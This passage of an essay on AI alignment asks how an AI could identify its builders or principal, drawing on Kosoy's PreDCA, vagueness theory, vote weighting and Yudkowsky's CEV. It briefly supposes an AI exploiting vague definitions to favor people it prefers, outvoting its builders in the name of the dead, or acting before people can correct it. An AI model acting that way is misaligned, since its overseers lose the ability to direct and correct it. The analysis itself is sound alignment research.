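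These steps do not use precursors. The AI starts running in a room with one person, who can see all its outputs and whom it can watch through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop between them early in the AI's history, which the AI has with nobody else. The protocol originally looked for anyone who could have prevented the AI, but now it looks for the person in front of the AI. This is probably an improvement for Kosoy's purposes, since the old first step let in nearly everyone and later steps had to remove them. It also means that the most developed proposal of this type no longer tries to identify the AI's makers.

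Kosoy warns that the designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and keep other agents out of the room, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter.

She assumes a single user for simplicity and says that extending the method to groups is "left as an exercise to the reader". In a footnote, she speculates that this extension may be unnecessary, because the AI could bring about cooperation among all the agents who could have affected its creation, or the creation of a similar AI. These agents are roughly the same as the precursors, including the cat and the aliens, unless something determines how much each of them counts.

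PreDCA is not close to practical use. In 2023 Kosoy described it as an informal model, which she expected to become first a rigorous but unrealistic model and then something nearer to a design. She made this work a second priority until the underlying theory of agents was much further along, and she left open whether the eventual algorithm would resemble today's deep learning.

When Kosoy wrote *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request for money to hire a third researcher, her group consisted of herself and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The request raised nothing. It describes Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for a protocol whose safety the group might eventually prove, and says the group is working on the theory of learning from structured patterns, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interaction between several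 agents. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists a talk by Kosoy on "Ambiguous Online Learning", which is part of the same foundational work.

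## Weights instead of a cutoff

Kosoy's idea of cooperation among everyone who could have affected an AI's creation leaves open how much each of them would count. If designers could answer that, the AI might not need a line between its builders and everyone else. It would instead give each person in its past a weight that determines how much they count. Drawing a line has problems that matter when assessing this idea.

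### What makes a cutoff arbitrary

The sorites paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the usual view is that Eubulides first formulated it in the 4th century BC. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. But if that holds at every step, removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain that is still a heap.

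The same argument works for builders. An engineer who spends three years on an AI puts in roughly 300,000 minutes. Imagine a line of people that starts with this engineer, where each person did one minute less of the same work than the person before. The engineer is a builder. One minute surely can't make the difference, so the second person is a builder too, and so is everyone else in the line, including the last person, who did nothing.

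The exact position of a cutoff in this line is arbitrary, since nothing favors 40,000 minutes over 40,001. But the cutoff still has a basis, because the line runs from a clear builder to a clear non-builder, and any sensible cutoff falls between them.

Other cutoffs have no basis. A time limit that includes the early engineers also includes the cleaner who came later. A minimum Shapley share can't work in the running example, because the ancestor's share is about eight times an engineer's. Both scales put the clear cases in the wrong order, so moving the cutoff doesn't help. A limit of ten generations has no vague region to fall in, because the engineer is a builder and the engineer's mother clearly isn't.

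If a scale ranks the clear cases correctly, the remaining arbitrariness affects only borderline people, such as an investor who helped choose the staff or someone who labeled data for a week.

### How to treat a borderline contributor

Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, and their theories have different implications for an AI. On the epistemic view, some exact number of minutes makes a person a builder, but nobody can find out what it is. The AI can then treat the question as ordinary uncertainty. If it thinks an investor has a 40 percent chance of being a builder, it can discount the investor's wishes accordingly. On a degree theory, the investor might be a builder to degree 0.4, and the AI would do much the same, so both views lead naturally to weights.

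Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, none of which is uniquely right. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, calls these meanings sharpenings. Each draws the line in a different place but gets all the clear cases right. A borderline contributor is a builder on some sharpenings and not on others. This view doesn't support a compromise such as giving the investor 40 percent of a builder's say, because every sharpening gives the investor either a full say or none.

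Williams considers two rules for acting on such cases. The first, Caprice, permits any action that is best on at least one sharpening. An AI could abuse this by picking whichever sharpening favors the people it would rather serve. The second, Randomize, removes that freedom. If 40 percent of the sharpenings recommend an action, the AI takes it with 40 percent probability.

Under either rule, the AI's later choices have to be consistent with its earlier ones. Otherwise it might buy equipment for a plan that makes sense only if the investor is a builder, and then sell the equipment at a loss, which makes sense only if the investor isn't. Doing nothing would have been better on every sharpening. Williams therefore has the agent discard any sharpening that conflicts with what it has already done.

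This makes early decisions very influential. Williams imagines 99 borderline color patches running from almost definitely red to almost definitely not red, with 100 equally good places to draw the line. An agent who sees only the 91st patch has a 9 percent chance of calling it red. If the agent has already called the first 90 red, the chance is 90 percent. With 99 borderline contributors instead of patches, anyone who gets the AI to accept the 90th person raises the 91st person's chance of being accepted tenfold.

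The philosopher Adam Elga found another problem. Suppose the AI can help the investor now, refuse now, or wait and collect a small bonus before deciding. It knows that if it waits, it will then choose at random. On a sharpening that counts the investor as a builder, helping now is better than risking a random refusal later. On a sharpening that doesn't, refusing now is better than risking a random decision to help. So every sharpening recommends acting at once, even though waiting and then making either choice would be better than making the same choice now. Williams agrees that waiting is right and looks for ways to repair the rule, such as choosing a whole plan at the start. The flaw would be dangerous in an AI unsure who its principal is, because waiting gives people time to correct the AI.

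Williams (2016), in *Vagueness as Indecision*, explores the idea that doubt about a borderline case is practical doubt about whether to treat it as a genuine case. If so, an AI that knew every detail of its history could still be unsure whether to count the investor as a creator, because that would still have to be decided. Its designers may be better placed than the AI to make that decision.

### A weight for everyone and a veto for no one

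Political theorists face a similar problem when they ask who should vote. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving each person power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. People with no stake get no power, so there is no separate question of whom to include. A cutoff is also a set of weights, but with only two values. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that ordinary elections already use unequal weights, since each voter counts equally and outsiders count for zero.

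In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a similar rule with a simple case. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who favors it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail with equal votes but pass with weighted votes.

To favor its builders, an AI would have to base the weights on contribution. A customer whose business depends on the AI may have more at stake than an engineer who has left the company. The AI would then do whatever has the most weighted support. Nobody would have a veto, since an AI that needed the consent of everyone in its past could hardly do anything. (PreDCA's bargaining formula comes closer to a veto, because it rules out plans that leave any possible user worse off than the default.)

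Weighting by contribution also encourages people to buy influence. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would gain power under their rule because those people have interests in many decisions. If weight depended on contribution, a rich person could gain power directly by paying for more of the project.

One might expect tiny weights to be harmless. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that a voter with one vote, facing three voters with two votes each, can never change the result. But an AI's past contains a great many people. Suppose 1,000 builders have a weight of 1 each, and let everyone else ever born, about 117 billion people by PRB's estimate, have a smaller weight w. The others hold half the total when

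w = 1,000 / 117,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000085,

which is 8.5 billionths of a builder's weight.

| Weight of each other person | Their share of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 millionth | 99% |
| 100 billionths | 92% |
| 10 billionths | 54% |
| 1 billionth | 10% |
| 0.1 billionths | 1% |

No one can measure contributions this precisely. Even the ancestor's score for influence over content, seven millionths of a bit against an engineer's 2.25 bits, would be far too large, because if everyone else ever born had as much influence, they would together account for 99.7 percent of the total.

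A group can hold a large share of the weight and still have little effect. If the 117 billion people voted independently, as if by tossing coins, their votes would almost cancel out. With each vote worth 8.5 billionths of a builder's, the typical surplus on one side would be about 0.003 of a builder's vote. But if 51 percent of them favored the same side, the surplus would be worth 20 builders' votes. Small weights matter when many people want the same thing, and people in the past shared many wishes that the builders might reject. For example, many of them lived in societies that took slavery for granted.

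About 109 billion of these people are dead, and most left no record of what they wanted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest trustees for people who can't represent their own interests. Here the AI would be the trustee. It would have to guess what the dead wanted, and it could use those guesses to outvote its builders.

### Weights that shrink with each generation

Designers could try to keep the ancestors' total small by reducing the weight with distance. Let a builder have weight 1, each parent r, each grandparent r², and so on. Generation n has 2ⁿ places in the family tree, with weight rⁿ each. The total weight of a builder's ancestors is

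2r + (2r)² + (2r)³ + … = 2r / (1 − 2r).

This sum is finite only if r is below 1/2. The builder outweighs his or her own ancestors only if the sum is less than 1, which requires r to be below 1/4.

| r | Total weight of a builder's ancestors |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.49 | 49 |
| 0.50 or more | no limit |

Real family trees have a beginning, so the total is always finite, but it can still be very large. If the value is 1/2, matching the share of a child's genes that each parent supplies, every generation as a whole weighs as much as the builder. Over the 160 generations back to the Bronze Age farmer, the ancestors together have 160 times the builder's weight. Adding builders doesn't lower this ratio, because each one brings another family tree.

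These sums count an ancestor once for every place he or she fills in the tree. Counting each person only once would lower the totals, but distant ancestors would still number in the millions or billions.

Counting teachers, friends and favorite authors makes the limit on r stricter. If m people shaped each person in the chain, the same calculation with m in place of 2 shows that a builder outweighs all these influences combined only if r is below 1/(2m). With 50 influences on each person, r has to be below 1/100.

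Raising r from 0.24 to 0.26 shifts most of the weight from the builders to their ancestors, and the AI's history gives no reason to prefer either number. Even at 0.24, an engineer's parents together have almost half as much weight as the engineer. A designer who sets r is choosing the principal, just as a designer who sets a ten-year limit is, but the value of r makes it harder to see whom the designer has chosen.

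### Serving humanity as a whole

Designers could instead accept the wide circle of creators. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that starts from humanity's volition, roughly "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act on those that strongly agree with one another.

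The programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. To defend this, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing such an AI and feared getting it wrong. They wouldn't follow advice to serve him or his friends, but they might accept advice to include everyone, and they would want him to follow the same advice. Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over how the AI starts, and nobody gains a larger vote by being counted as a programmer.

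Yudkowsky still has to specify who counts. He starts with "humanity's billions as they exist today" and lets them decide whether to admit chimpanzees. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, also refers to currently existing humans. The dead and the unborn get no direct say, though the living may care about them. Infants are alive but still a difficult case, because an infant's wishes, extrapolated in isolation, might not lead toward becoming an ordinary adult. Yudkowsky would leave that question to the extrapolated majority. He concedes that a majority might also vote to exclude a minority, and sees no way to rule this out in advance without the programmers taking over.

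This boundary is easier to defend than most because the species linking humans to their ape-like ancestors are extinct, which leaves a wide gap between living humans and living chimpanzees. The full line of past generations forms a sorites series, since each closely resembled the one before. Some living cases are still unclear, such as patients who will never regain consciousness, but they are a small fraction of eight billion people.

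If the designers want an AI that treats everyone fairly, this approach succeeds without any theory of who built the AI, but it does not produce an AI that carries out its builders' wishes. It is also extremely demanding, and the later summary recommends it only for a very advanced AI whose designers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets.

It also doesn't entirely remove the need to identify the builders. If the young AI finds humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants it to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. The programmers are also allowed to switch it off before its final launch, but not to steer it. The AI therefore has to recognize its programmers before that launch, when it is most likely to need correction.

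### People on whom several criteria agree

Yudkowsky also warns against trying one starting point after another until the result suits the programmers, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow about three tries, which would give the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. By the same measure, designers who compared a dozen definitions of "builder" and kept the one whose list they liked best would have about 3.6 bits.

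They could reduce this influence by accepting only people who meet most or all of several criteria. In the running example, suppose one engineer, E1, picks the training objective and the others carry out a settled design. The lead approves the project and checks the work, and the whole team wants the AI to exist.

| Contributor | Part of an actual cause | Normality | No independent free act intervenes | Influence over content | Intention and own work | Criteria met |
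|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| C | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| I1, I2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| L | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| E2 to E5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| E1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

Requiring either two or three criteria excludes the ancestor and the chip plant and keeps everyone else. Requiring four leaves only the lead and the engineers, who are probably the people an ordinary speaker would name.

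However, the result depends on which criteria we include. Suppose we add the but-for test, a degree of responsibility of 1, a Shapley share above 5 percent and a share of sufficient sets above 10 percent. Each of these picks out only the ancestor, the chip plant and the lead. The ancestor now meets five of the nine criteria, a majority, while E2 to E5 meet only four. The four additions all measure how indispensable someone was, so they shouldn't count as four separate criteria. But the AI would need a way to decide how much two criteria overlap.

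Kasher and Rubinstein prove a more general limit in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, where they study how to combine the opinions of a society whose members disagree about who belongs to a group. We can replace the members with criteria. Suppose one criterion accepts contributors 1 and 2, another accepts 1 and 3, and a third accepts 2 and 3. No contributor is accepted by all three criteria, so a unanimity rule excludes everyone, while a majority rule includes all three contributors even though each criterion rejects one of them.

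Their theorem assumes that each opinion includes some people and excludes others, and that the combined answer must do so too. It adds two conditions:

- If all the opinions agree about a person, the combined answer follows them.
- The answer about each person depends only on the opinions about that person.

The only rules that satisfy both conditions copy one opinion and ignore the rest. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*. The result also holds when the opinions come from criteria, as long as there are at least three contributors.

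An AI that combines criteria must therefore give up one of these requirements. It may be safest to give up the requirement that it always finds somebody. An AI that counts only people who meet every criterion can stop and ask for help if it finds no one. This works well if the criteria are really different and a core of people meets them all. However, it can leave out too many people, since only E1 meets all five criteria in the table.

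Kasher and Rubinstein also give conditions under which the only acceptable rule is to count everyone who claims to be a member. That rule might suit a political movement, but if membership brings control over an AI, almost anyone has a reason to claim it. Cho and Saporiti study strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting an opinion. Such rules don't stop people from changing the facts. A person who wants to count as a builder could take a job on the project for a week, or refuse to document some essential code so that nobody else can maintain it. Requiring several criteria makes this harder, because the person would also have to influence the design and work toward the AI's completion, and someone who did all of that might in fact be a builder.

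### When the cutoff makes no difference

An arbitrary cutoff is harmless if the AI's decision doesn't depend on it. The AI could work out what it would do under every reasonable cutoff and act only if the answer is always the same. In Williams's terms, it would look for an action that is best on every sharpening.

Suppose 1,000 people are clearly builders, another 200 are borderline, and everyone who counts has one vote. If the clear builders favor a plan by 700 to 300, it passes wherever the cutoff falls, because even if all 200 borderline people count and vote against it, the result is 700 to 500. If the clear builders favor it by only 550 to 450, the borderline people could reverse the result. The cutoff cannot change the result when the margin among the clear builders is larger than the number of borderline people.

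The word "reasonable" is also vague, but this need not cause trouble. With a margin of 400, the AI doesn't have to know whether there are 200 borderline people or 210. It does need a scale that ranks the clear cases correctly. Otherwise, some of the cutoffs it considers will count the ancestor as a creator but not the engineers.

This answer works best when the people near the boundary agree with those inside it, as they would on whether the AI should avoid killing people. It works badly when the boundary separates people with opposing interests. For example, counting the investors as creators may change the AI's answer about whether profits should go to them or to the staff. Control over the AI is likely to divide people in the same way.

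When the cutoffs disagree, the AI has to wait or ask someone, which favors whoever opposes change. A faction that opposed a plan could recruit people with doubtful claims to be builders until they outnumbered the plan's margin of support. None of them would have to be accepted as builders, because doubt about their status would be enough to stop the AI from acting.
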